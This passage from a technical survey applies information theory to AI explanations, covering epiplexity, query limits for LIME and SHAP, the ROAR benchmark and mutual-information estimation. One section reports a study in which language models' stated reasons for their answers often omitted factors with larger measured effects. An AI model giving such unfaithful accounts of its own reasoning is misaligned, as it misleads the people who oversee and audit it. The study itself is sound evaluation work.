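- the time-bounded entropy H_T(D) as the average number of bits that P* still needs to record the data.

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", measures the structure that the reader can learn, while time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to them. A sequence of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best model of it is a very short program that treats all sequences as equally likely. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 is low in both.

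Computation can increase both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a much longer sequence of n bits that no fast program can tell apart from coin tosses. Because the seed determines the sequence, the sequence has at most k bits of Shannon entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that it has nearly n bits of time-bounded entropy (apparent randomness) for a reader limited to fast programs, but almost no epiplexity (structure the reader can learn). The proof assumes that such generators exist, as modern cryptography does.

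Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler estimate adds up the amounts by which the loss on each new batch exceeds the final loss. If the losses are 5, 3 and 2 bits and then stay at 2, the estimate is 3 + 1 = 4 bits. The estimate is low for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once.

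This method is a heuristic. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result need not be a bound on anything. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more rigorous method, which trains a "student" network on samples from a "teacher". The student generates candidate samples, and the teacher selects the one the student learns from. A record of these choices is enough to rebuild the student. Each choice takes roughly KL(teacher‖student) bits to record, which is little when the two networks nearly agree. The total is an upper limit on how much information the student has absorbed. Finzi and colleagues found that the heuristic's estimate was usually several times larger, but that the two methods ranked datasets similarly.

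### Experiments on information created by computation

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a fixed rule updates each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. An ideal reader could calculate the final row exactly, so its conditional entropy given the first row is zero under every rule. For the language models, however, the final row was much harder to predict under some rules than others.

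| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model soon predicted the repeating patterns | Low | Low |
| 30 | The loss did not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | The loss kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

Another experiment with rule 54 is closer to the puzzle of reasoning models. One version of the model had to predict the final row directly, and another wrote out the intermediate rows first. The direct version did better with little computing power, and its epiplexity rose as it learned more of the patterns the rule produces. Above a certain amount of computing power, the version that wrote out the steps suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped. Finzi and colleagues think it had probably learned the short rule itself and was applying it repeatedly. The intermediate rows contain no Shannon information beyond the first row, but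 writing them out allowed the model to use a simple method.

The order of the data can also matter. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games that put either the moves or the final board first. By the chain rule, the total Shannon information is the same in both orders. But it is easy to work out the board from the moves and hard to reconstruct the moves from the board, and the data had more time-bounded entropy and more epiplexity when the board came first. After some further training, the models that had learned the board-first order were about as good at chess puzzles as the others and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

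Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task. They also define a conditional version for predicting Y from X, but it measures the length of the best program, not the accuracy of its predictions. The program for an exclusive-or is very short, so its epiplexity is low, even though it lets a reader who could only guess Y predict it with certainty. Epiplexity therefore can't be used to determine whether an explanation will help someone predict Y.

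Epiplexity may be more useful for choosing training data, and *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) develops it for this purpose. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) tests this use with 26 programs that generate artificial data. Language models trained first on data with higher estimated epiplexity tended to predict ordinary text better afterwards (the rank correlation between epiplexity and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was −0.64). The final loss on the artificial data did not predict how well the models did on ordinary text. But epiplexity was worse at ranking programs from the same search. In two out of three searches, an earlier program had higher epiplexity than the final one, although the final one led to better predictions.

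### Ease of use or information?

One objection is that V-information and epiplexity measure how easy information is to use, and should not be called "information". Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make this case in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, a study of "probes", which are models that predict linguistic properties from a language model's numerical codes. Many researchers preferred simple probes because a powerful one might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the codes contain. Pimentel and colleagues reject this distinction, arguing that if the aim is to measure mutual information, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate.

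They also prove that the codes from BERT, a language model from 2018, have exactly as much information about the property as the original sentence. The codes cannot have more, because BERT computes them from the sentence, and they cannot have less if different sentences always receive different codes, which is almost certain. BERT does change how easy the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a more formal definition of ease of extraction. By the same reasoning, the exclusive-or explanation gives the logistic reader existing evidence about Y in a more convenient form, but no new evidence.

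Mutual information is a poor predictor of what real probes achieve. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's codes with a control that used only the identity of each word. In theory, the codes must have at least as much information about the part of speech as the control, but the estimates were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages because the probes had to learn from limited data.

Pimentel and Cotterell, two of the same researchers, later proposed Bayesian mutual information to measure ease of extraction. If the reader's possible beliefs leave out the true distribution, then under some technical conditions Bayesian mutual information approaches V-information, not Shannon's measure, as the data grow. Like the other measures, Shannon's can thus be seen as measuring ease of extraction for an assumed reader, in this case one with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the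 distribution.

Choosing V is a more serious difficulty. If the logistic rules can include the product of A and B, the reader can work out the exclusive-or from the input, and the explanation adds nothing. Similarly, *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of simulated market data can collapse once the learner receives the simulator's code.

Finzi and colleagues add that V limits how long a rule takes to use, but not how long it takes to find. In the encryption example, if V contained every fast program, it would include one with the private key built in. Messages encrypted with that key would then have as much usable information as the decrypted text, although nobody could find the program in practice. The example works only because V excludes such programs. Finzi and colleagues' own estimates also count training time.

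The amount of usable information therefore depends on both the explanation and the reader, and it means little unless V resembles what the people or models receiving the explanation can compute. Varying V can also help show where a gain comes from. If the explanation only saves the reader some computation, the gain disappears once V includes that computation, but if it reports a biopsy the reader has not seen, some of the gain remains however many rules we add to V.

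## Theorems and tests on what explanations reveal about the model

The limits in the earlier sections are on what explanations can reveal about the label, but many people who ask for an explanation want to know about the model. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would have changed the decision, and an auditor may ask whether the model relies on the applicant's address. Even an ideal reader, who knows everything about how the label depends on the input, can learn such things from an explanation computed from the input, because that reader may still not know which model made the prediction.

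Let M be the model, and suppose the reader assigns a probability to each possible model. For a reader who has the input X and the prediction Ŷ, the explanation E provides I(M;E|X,Ŷ) bits of information about the model. This quantity can be positive because the program that writes E has access to M and the reader doesn't.

Suppose a clinic uses one of the two models from the first section, and the reader considers them equally likely. One predicts the condition when the score is high (2 or 3), and the other when it is extreme (0 or 3). At a score of 0 or 2 the models disagree, so the prediction already reveals which one is in use. At 1 or 3 they agree, and an explanation such as "because the score is high" provides 1 bit about the model. On average the explanation adds 0.5 bits about the model, but nothing about whether the patient is ill. The explanation also lets the reader predict what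 the model will do with the next patient.

If the reader already has the model, E is a function of things the reader knows, and an ideal reader again learns nothing.

Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, gave early definitions of valid and complete explanation methods, with the model's output as the target. A method is valid if someone could predict the output from the explanation, and complete if nothing in the input that is independent of the explanation predicts the output well. They proved that valid methods are complete when there are two possible outputs. An explanation that only repeats the prediction meets both definitions but tells a reader who already has the prediction nothing new. Later researchers have studied how much an explanation can reveal beyond the prediction.

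### How many queries an explanation needs

LIME and KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP scores, treat the model as a black box. They hide random subsets of the input's features, record the model's output each time, and fit a linear formula to the results. The weights in the formula are the explanation. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) analyses this procedure as communication over a noisy channel. The message is the set of features that matter to the model, and each query to the model is one use of the channel.

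If k of the d features matter and every set of k is equally likely, naming the right set takes

log₂ (d choose k)

bits. With 100 features, of which 5 matter, there are 75,287,520 possible sets, so the message has about 26.2 bits. If the model answers only yes or no, each query provides at most 1 bit, and identifying the set with certainty takes at least 27 queries.

With fewer queries, the chance of success falls quickly. Twenty yes-or-no answers have about a million possible patterns, and each pattern can lead to only one guess, so no method can find the right set more than about 1.4 per cent of the time. Removing another query halves that limit.

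Karakaya and Ercetin's main theorem is a general version of this argument. The rate R is the number of bits in the message divided by the number of queries T. The capacity C is the most information that one query can provide, on average, about the model's weights. If R exceeds C, the probability of error is at least 1 − e^(−AT) for some positive constant A, so it approaches 1 as the problem and the number of queries grow together. Fano's inequality would show only that this probability cannot approach 0.

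The theorem assumes that all messages are equally likely and that the noise is independent across answers. Its formal statement also allows the choice of query to depend on the hidden set. The proof fails in that case because the queries could reveal the set, but a real explainer does not know the hidden set.

When the model returns a number, a query can provide more than 1 bit. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, the amount is

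½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance).

A ratio of 3 gives 1 bit, and a ratio of 200 gives about 3.8. Some of those bits are about how large the weights are, not which features have them. This makes Karakaya and Ercetin's second theorem less convincing. According to that theorem, an exhaustive search almost always finds the right set if R is below C, but C includes the bits about weight size, which may not help identify the set.

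The analysis also shows why short explanations need fewer queries. Giving each of 100 features one of 16 possible weights takes 400 bits, about 15 times as many as naming the five features that matter.

To test the theory, Karakaya and Ercetin simulated a linear model in which 2 of 12 features mattered, so there were 66 possible pairs and identifying the right one took about 6 bits of information. They compared three ways of finding the pair from the same queries. Exhaustive search began to succeed roughly when the estimated information from the queries passed 6 bits. Lasso, the kind of regression associated with LIME, needed more queries, and ordinary regression, which resembles KernelSHAP, needed the most. So for some numbers of queries, the answers contained enough information to identify the pair, but both regression methods still failed.

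Another experiment used a photograph of an astronaut and an artificial model that added up the brightness of the face. With 300 queries, the explanation located the face well when the image had far fewer than 150 segments, but was almost useless at around 300. Karakaya and Ercetin conclude that fine-grained explanations need more information than the queries provide. But regression also tends to fail when it has as many unknown weights as observations. Specifying any subset of 300 segments takes at most 300 bits, or 1 bit per query, so a better method might have succeeded. Karakaya and Ercetin did not try an exhaustive search in this experiment.

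In a third experiment, Karakaya and Ercetin removed the noise and let pairs of features interact. Both regression methods kept making errors, because no linear formula fits such a model. They treat this misfit as a loss of information in the channel. A method that could represent the interactions might recover some of that information, so the errors may reflect the limits of linear explanations more than the limits of querying.

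### When an explanation rules anything out

Even an exact explanation, computed with unlimited queries, may reveal little about what the model does on other inputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues study explanations of single predictions by models for tabular data in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026). They represent what the reader already knows about the model as a class of possible models, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of splits.

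The prediction rules out every model in the class that would have given a different output for this case. The explanation then rules out every remaining model that it would not fit. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if it further limits what the model could do on other cases. More exactly, for a large enough random sample of cases, there must be a positive probability that the explanation rules out some pattern of outputs that was still possible before it.

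They apply this definition to SHAP scores and three other kinds of explanation. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each feature. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 40,000 and age under 50", together with the share of matching cases that receive the same prediction. A counterfactual is another case that receives a different prediction.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
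|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | A function whose gradient is limited and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP scores | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | A tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
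| Nearest possible counterfactual | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The proofs of the negative results all use the same idea. Suppose the reader knows only that the model is differentiable, and learns its gradient for one applicant. Take any differentiable model that makes the right prediction for that applicant, and any finite sample of other applicants. We can change the model in a tiny region around the first applicant so that it has that gradient there, without changing its output for anyone in the sample. So learning the gradient doesn't let the reader rule out any pattern of outputs for the sample.

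This also works for SHAP scores, even though they depend on the model's outputs across much of the input space. The scores for one case depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that case. A deep enough tree can isolate each sampled case in a tiny region that avoids all those points. It can then give the sampled cases any outputs while keeping the SHAP scores the same.

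Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations if the anchors do not overlap. This matters because people sometimes average many SHAP explanations to describe a whole model.

An explanation becomes informative when the reader also knows a limit on how abruptly the model's output can change. Suppose a lender approves applicants with positive scores, and the score can change by at most 2 for each unit of distance between applicants. If a rejected counterfactual has a score of −0.4, the lender must also reject everyone within a distance of 0.2 of it. Given the limit and the score, the reader can therefore infer the decision for a whole region instead of a single point. A guarantee that the counterfactual is the nearest possible has a similar effect, because every case closer to the original one must receive the original prediction. In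 practice, search programs usually find a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

An explanation can count as informative even if the reader learns very little from it. For example, a decision tree with three levels of splits has at most eight leaves. The original case uses one and the counterfactual uses another, which leaves six for fitting other cases instead of seven. That difference is enough to make the counterfactual informative. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

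"Uninformative" is also weaker than it sounds, because the definition counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. A reader who thinks smooth models are much more probable than jagged ones can learn a lot from a gradient, because it makes some outputs for similar applicants more probable than others. I(M;E|X,Ŷ) is then positive even though the explanation is uninformative in Günther and colleagues' sense. They leave such probabilistic reasoning to later work. Their result matters most when the reader cannot safely assume the model is simple, as in a legal challenge.

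### Complete explanations and program length

An explanation at the other extreme would let someone work out everything the model does. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that four conditions cannot all hold: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is completely faithful, and people can understand the explanation. Understanding is hard to define mathematically, so they require only that the explanation be short, which is necessary for understanding it.

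They call an explanation e completely faithful for an input x if a fixed program can use it to calculate, to any precision, the probability Q(y|x) that the model gives each output y. They measure the complexity of the task by C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that prints the output y when given x. With |e| as the length of the explanation in bits, their theorem is

−log₂ Q(y|x) + |e| + 2 log₂(|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

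where the constant c does not depend on the model, the input or the output.

The first term is the model's penalty in the card-guessing game. The inequality holds because the explanation can be part of a program that prints y. Someone who can calculate Q can assign each output a codeword, with shorter codewords for more likely outputs, so that y takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the codeword together determine y, so their combined length cannot be much less than that of the shortest program that prints y. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

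Averaged over real cases, the inequality implies that a model with a low penalty on a complex task cannot have a very short, completely faithful explanation. Suppose the correct outputs have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's average penalty is 2,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, the explanation must average nearly 8,000 bits.

Entropy could not replace program length here. If the input determines the correct output, H(Y|X) is zero however complicated the rule is, but C(y|x) can still be large. Suzuki and Wang also show that the complexity of the formula for the true probabilities is the wrong measure, so they average the complexity of individual outputs instead.

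The theorem supports their conclusion less strongly than they suggest. A program can always print y by containing a copy of it, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of y, and the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output. For a yes-or-no prediction, the minimum length is close to zero, since a very short program can print either answer. The 8,000 bits in the example above are about 1,140 characters of plain text, or roughly half a page. The result matters more for large outputs such as images, where even an explanation of the minimum length could be too long to read.

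A complete explanation of the model's behaviour on all inputs would presumably have to be much longer, but the evidence for this is indirect. The source code and parameters of an open model are a completely faithful explanation of it. Suzuki and Wang calculate that 7 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each take up 56 billion bits. Someone reading day and night at an ordinary speed would read about 4 billion bits of text a year, so reading the parameters would take 14 years. This shows that people cannot read the parameters, but it does not rule out a shorter explanation.

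Suzuki and Wang recommend that regulators assume explanations will always be incomplete. That seems sensible in practice, but the theorem does not cover nearly faithful explanations, which may be good enough for most purposes. It also does not account for running time, so a short program that took a century to run would count as a short explanation even though nobody could use it to predict the model's behaviour.

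### A benchmark that rewards blurring

Researchers also use benchmarks to compare explanations of real models. One of the best known for image classifiers is RemOve-And-Retrain (ROAR). An explanation method gives every pixel an importance score. The researchers delete the highest-scoring pixels from the training and test images, train a new classifier on what is left, and measure its accuracy. They rate the explanation as better if accuracy falls more, because the deleted pixels apparently mattered more.

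Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, use a conditional form of the data-processing inequality to test whether a better score means more information about the model. Suppose a program turns a map of importance scores E into another map E′ without any access to the model or the image. For any fixed image, M → E → E′ is then a Markov chain, so

I(M;E′|X) ≤ I(M;E|X),

where M now includes the choice of explanation method as well as the model. It is important to condition on X, because both maps depend on the image, and the inequality has to separate what they reveal about the model from what they reveal about the image.

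The ROAR score, however, depends on how much information about the label remains in the altered image. Song and colleagues give an example in which the two measures move in opposite directions. The input is two independent fair bits, and the label equals the first. Depending on M, the explanation marks either the first bit or the second as important, each half of the time, so it carries 1 bit about M. ROAR sets the marked bit to zero, and the best new classifier is right 75 per cent of the time. If the explanation instead always marks the first bit, it carries no information about M, but accuracy falls to 50 per cent, so the ROAR score improves.

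To test whether this happens with real images, Song and colleagues blurred the maps from several explanation methods and two simple baselines. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (photographs of birds), and deleted 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the pixels. This gave 81 comparisons for each kind of blurring, and they averaged each comparison over five runs.

| Change to the map | Comparisons in which ROAR improved | Comparisons in which ROAD improved |
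|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |
| Max-pooling (each score becomes the highest one nearby) | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

ROAD is a later version of the benchmark, designed partly to stop the shape of the deleted region from revealing the label. ROAD had the same problem with blurring.

The likely reason is that deleting connected regions destroys more information about the label than deleting scattered pixels, which a classifier can partly fill in from their neighbours. Song and colleagues tested this with deletions that ignored the model. On the bird photographs, the new classifier's accuracy was 71 per cent after they deleted half the pixels at random, but 28 per cent after they deleted a single random rectangle of the same area. Before any blurring, the smoothness of the deleted regions accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending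 on the dataset and the share of pixels deleted.

The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, so blurring changed them little and had no consistent effect. Many of the individual differences were also small. Song and colleagues did not estimate the mutual information directly, and did not need to, because the inequality guarantees that blurring adds no information about the model.

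Blurring might still make a map easier for people to use, since they can't take in all the information it contains, but ROAR does not measure that. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the maps' smoothness alongside the scores. Researchers could also blur every method's maps before comparing them. If a new method's advantage then disappears, it may have come only from smoother maps.

### Testing the reasons that language models give

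When a language model explains its own answer, it may name factors that had little influence on that answer. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the input and observing what the model did. In one task, a model matched 100 invented clients, each described by 18 facts, with one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of 100 invented prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or an attempt to extract data. The model also had to name, in order, the three factors that most influenced its answer.

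Pawar and colleagues then gave each factor two scores, each based on three trials.

- The necessity score is the share of trials in which the answer changed when they changed or removed only that factor.
- The sufficiency score is the share in which the answer stayed the same when they kept that factor and hid the others. For the risk ratings, they also kept the ordinary request.

They tested eight systems: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort.

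| | Choosing an advisor | Rating risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the stated order and necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation between the stated order and sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An unnamed factor was more necessary than the weakest named one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor was more sufficient than the weakest named one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The stated reasons therefore contained some information about the models' behaviour, but they often left out a factor that had a larger measured effect. In the risk task, jailbreak attempts (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) were the most common stated reason, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more.

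The rates for choosing an advisor are high partly because there are many alternatives. The test compares the weakest of three named factors with the strongest of 15 unnamed ones, and each factor gets only three trials, so an unnamed factor will sometimes come out ahead by chance. On average, the three named factors had a necessity score of 0.584, slightly above the 0.561 for the three strongest unnamed ones.

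The two scores can also miss real influence when factors work together. If either of two facts is enough to produce the answer, changing one of them has no effect, so neither appears necessary. If the answer depends on an exclusive-or of two facts, both are necessary but neither is sufficient. When the models chose an advisor, the named factors ranked differently on necessity and sufficiency, with correlations between the two rankings of only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. A stated reason can therefore fail one test and still describe the model's behaviour correctly.

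Consistency is not good evidence of accuracy either, because a model can give the same wrong reason every time. When the models had to choose from a fixed list of factor names instead of using their own words, their reasons changed much less often when they saw the same input again. In the advisor task, the share of the three positions that changed fell from 93 to 24 per cent.

More reasoning improved GPT-5.4's choice of which factors to name. The share of answers that left out a more sufficient factor fell from 76 per cent without reasoning to 40 per cent at the highest setting in the advisor task, and from 25 to 3 per cent in the risk task. The order of the named factors improved less steadily. In the advisor task, its correlation with necessity rose from 0.19 without reasoning to 0.45 at the medium setting, then fell to 0.35 at the highest.

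## Estimating information from samples

Song, Cha and Seo could test ROAR without estimating mutual information, but researchers who want to know how much information an explanation adds must estimate it from a sample of cases.

The obvious way to estimate mutual information is to count how many patients at each test score are ill. Among 1,000 patients, about 250 get each of the four scores, so the share who are ill at each score is close to the true chance. The formula for mutual information then gives about 0.390 bits, with a typical error of 0.02 or 0.03. But suppose the clinic also records the time of each test to the second. Every record is now different and appears with only one outcome, so the estimated chance of illness for each record is either 0 or 1. This makes the estimate of H(Y|X) zero and the estimate of I(X;Y) 1 bit, although the time of the test has nothing to do with the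 illness.

Images and texts have the same problem, since almost every one is unique. Counting also fails to measure what E adds to X. Its estimate of H(Y|X) is already zero, so its estimate of I(Y;E|X) is zero too, even when E is a nurse's note that reveals the biopsy result.

Collecting more data is not a practical solution, because even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible values. A smooth distribution helps, since similar inputs then have similar probabilities, but it doesn't help enough. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) gives a rough argument that if the two variables have ten dimensions in total and their distribution changes noticeably over a tenth of each dimension's range, an accurate estimate takes far more than 10¹⁰ samples. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with recordings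 of many neurons, because the number of possible firing patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (Lynn, 2026) makes the problem manageable by assuming conditional independence, which greatly reduces how much there is to estimate, but the estimate's accuracy then depends on how well that assumption holds.

### Grouping similar inputs

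Grouping similar inputs into clusters, as Guo and colleagues do with X-rays, gives each cluster enough cases to estimate the chance of each label by counting. They make these estimates on one part of the data and check the resulting decisions on the other part. They try different numbers of clusters and keep the one with the highest payoff, as long as the payoff on the first part is less than 0.01 above the payoff on the second. A larger gap would suggest that the clusters were so small that the estimates fit individual cases.

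They also make sure all inputs in a cluster have the same prediction and belong to the same group of explanations, so that the grouped explanations cannot appear to add information.

Apart from any remaining overfitting, clustering can only lower the estimate, by an amount that depends on the clusters. Grouping the test scores into "high" and "low" keeps 0.278 of the 0.390 bits, while grouping them into "extreme" and "middle" keeps none. Guo and colleagues' estimate of about 0.12 for an X-ray is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

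### What a trained predictor can show

A more common method is to train a model to predict Y from X and measure its average log loss, the penalty in the card-guessing game, on new cases. Call this loss L. As Pimentel and colleagues show, it splits into two parts:

L = H(Y|X) + D,

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. D is the predictor's own error and is never negative, so

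I(X;Y) = H(Y) − L + D ≥ H(Y) − L.

The entropy H(Y) is easy to estimate if the label has few values. Subtracting the loss from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, which is exactly D below the true value.

For the medical test, the best logistic rule has a loss of about 0.617 bits, which gives a lower bound of 0.383 bits, 0.007 below the true value. A cruder model that assigns a 90 per cent chance of illness after a high score and 10 per cent after a low one has a loss of 0.786 bits, so its bound is 0.214. If it assigns 99 and 1 per cent instead, the loss rises to 1.340 bits and the bound falls to −0.340. That bound is valid but useless, even though the model's best guesses are still right 80 per cent of the time.

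The loss must come from cases the model did not see in training. A large network can memorise its training cases and reach a loss near zero on them, so using that loss can overestimate the information, as the naive count does.

A predictor cannot give an upper bound on I(X;Y). If every input in the sample is different, the same sample could have come from a population in which X determines Y through some complicated rule. Ruling this out requires an assumption, such as that Y has similar probabilities for similar inputs.

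### Estimators that compare real and mismatched pairs

Subtracting a loss from an entropy is harder when both variables are complicated. For I(X;E), the information an explanation gives about the input, this method requires the entropy of a text or an image, which is itself hard to estimate. Variational estimators don't need this entropy. They train a neural network T, called a critic, to tell real pairs, such as a review and its own explanation, from mismatched pairs, such as a review and another review's explanation. The better the critic can tell them apart, the more information the two variables share.

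The estimator MINE calculates

average of T over real pairs − ln(average of eᵀ over mismatched pairs).

With unlimited samples, this estimate never exceeds the true mutual information, and it equals the true value with the best critic. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The related NWJ estimator replaces the logarithm with a simpler term.

The averages of eᵀ cause trouble. A few mismatched pairs happen to fit together very well, and they can dominate the average even though most samples contain none of them. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that even with a perfect critic, the variance of NWJ from n mismatched pairs is at least

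(e^I − 1)/n,

where I is the true information in nats. MINE approaches the same minimum as n grows. If the true value is 10 nats and n is 64, NWJ's standard deviation is at least 18.5 nats, almost twice the quantity it is supposed to measure.

InfoNCE, also called CPC, is much steadier. For each input in a batch of n pairs, the critic has to pick the right partner from n candidates, and the estimate is ln n minus the critic's log loss. Since the loss cannot be negative, the estimate cannot exceed ln n. With batches of 128 the limit is 7 bits, and Abdelaleem and colleagues found that the estimates levelled off there as the true information kept rising. Measuring 20 bits would take batches of at least a million pairs, with about a trillion comparisons each.

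Neither fault matters much for a label with two values, because the information is then at most ln 2 nats. The minimum variance is therefore at most 1/n, and the ceiling no longer limits the estimate once a batch has more than a few pairs.

Song and Ermon also checked whether estimators satisfy basic properties of mutual information. One check adds a processed copy of a variable to the original, which should leave the estimate about the same. Another gives the estimator two independent copies of the data, which should double the estimate. On images, none of the estimators passed every check. Failing the first check is especially worrying here because an explanation computed from the input is a processed copy of it. The estimate could rise when the explanation is added to the input, even though the explanation cannot add information.

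In *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, Zhu and Rudzicz tried six estimators of I(X;E) on explanations of whether one sentence follows from another.

| Estimator | Average estimate of I(X;E), in nats |
|---|---|
| Difference of entropies | −197 |
| MINE | 2.01 |
| InfoNCE | 2.06 |
| SMILE (MINE with extreme values of eᵀ cut off) | 105 |
| CLUB | 119 |
| NWJ | 1,420,000 |

InfoNCE was chosen because its estimates varied least, but it had done badly on artificial data with true values of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 nats. Its mean squared error was 41, and an estimate of zero every time would have given 44. The highest scores for single explanations were 4.1589 nats, which is ln 64, the maximum InfoNCE estimate for the batch size of 64. Because these explanations had reached that ceiling, their scores cannot be used to tell which of them carried more information about the input.

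The method also requires turning each text into a list of numbers, and the choice of encoder changed the results. For highlighted words, the estimate was 3.41 nats with OpenAI's encoder and 0.06 nats with RoBERTa. The agreement between MINE and InfoNCE is therefore weak evidence that the true value is about 2 nats.

### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

A better estimator cannot remove all of these difficulties. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that calculates a lower bound from N samples and is right at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that for N of 50 or more, its answer will be at most

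2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96 per cent. A million samples can therefore guarantee no more than about 47 bits, even if the true information is hundreds of bits.

The proof uses the fact that mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. If a variable has a huge number of rare values, we can replace them with a smaller set, about N² times a constant, without making repeats likely in a sample of N. Samples from the two populations then look alike, but the entropy of the altered population is only about 2 ln N plus a constant. Since the method has to be right for that population too, it cannot safely report a higher number for the original.

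This limit matters for I(X;E), because a long explanation can share hundreds of bits with the input. It usually does not matter for I(X;Y), because the limit is 18.5 bits even with 50 samples, while a label with 1,000 classes has at most 10 bits of entropy and a yes-or-no label has at most 1. The remaining difficulty for such labels is finding a good predictor.

The theorem also applies only to guaranteed bounds. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies from the losses of trained models and subtracting one from the other. The result can be too high or too low, but it can be large when the information is large. They report good results on artificial data, but the same method gave Zhu and Rudzicz an estimate of −197 nats.

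### The guarantee for V-information

V-information, the fall in loss available to a reader restricted to the rules in V, is easier to estimate because the definition does not require finding every pattern in the data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* proves an error guarantee for it. Suppose the natural logarithm of every probability a rule can state lies between −B and B. We estimate the V-information by finding the rules with the lowest loss on N samples. With a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, the error is then at most

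4𝓡 + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity of V, which measures how well the rules in V can fit random noise. For many families, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If V contains every possible rule and every input is unique, the rules can fit any labels perfectly, so 𝓡 does not shrink and the estimate reduces to the naive count.

The guarantee is conservative. If every stated probability is between 1 and 99 per cent, B is about 4.6. With 10,000 samples and 95 per cent confidence, the second term alone is 0.36 bits, and getting it below 0.10 bits takes about 130,000 samples. In practice, testing one trained model on new cases measures its loss much more precisely. The more important difference from the other estimators is that a finite sample can approximate V-information, provided that V is simple enough. V-information measures the information available to readers who use the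 rules in V, and it may be far from I(X;Y).

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons suggest that estimators can work well on complicated data if the relationship between the variables is simple. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested variables with 500 dimensions whose dependence came from only ten hidden ones, and got reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples. Reliability depended on the number of hidden dimensions. Most neural estimators give no indication when they have failed. Abdelaleem and colleagues repeat each estimate on smaller subsets of the data to check whether the answer still depends on the sample size, and they report confidence intervals.

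Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, paired images that had nothing in common except their class. With ten equally common classes, the mutual information between paired images is known to be ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10.

| Estimator | Error on MNIST pixels, in nats | Error on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 16 numbers, in nats |
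|---|---|---|
| KSG, which uses distances between neighbouring points | Too slow | 0.00 |
| MINE | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 0.02 |
| InfoNCE | Too slow | 0.01 |
| MINDE-C, which uses diffusion models | 0.51 | 0.12 |

On raw CIFAR-10 pixels, the estimators with critics failed completely. Compressing each image to 16 numbers first made the same methods almost perfect. But the compression suited this test because the images in a pair shared only their class, which the 16 numbers evidently preserved. If an explanation depended on a small detail that the compression removed, the estimate would miss that information.

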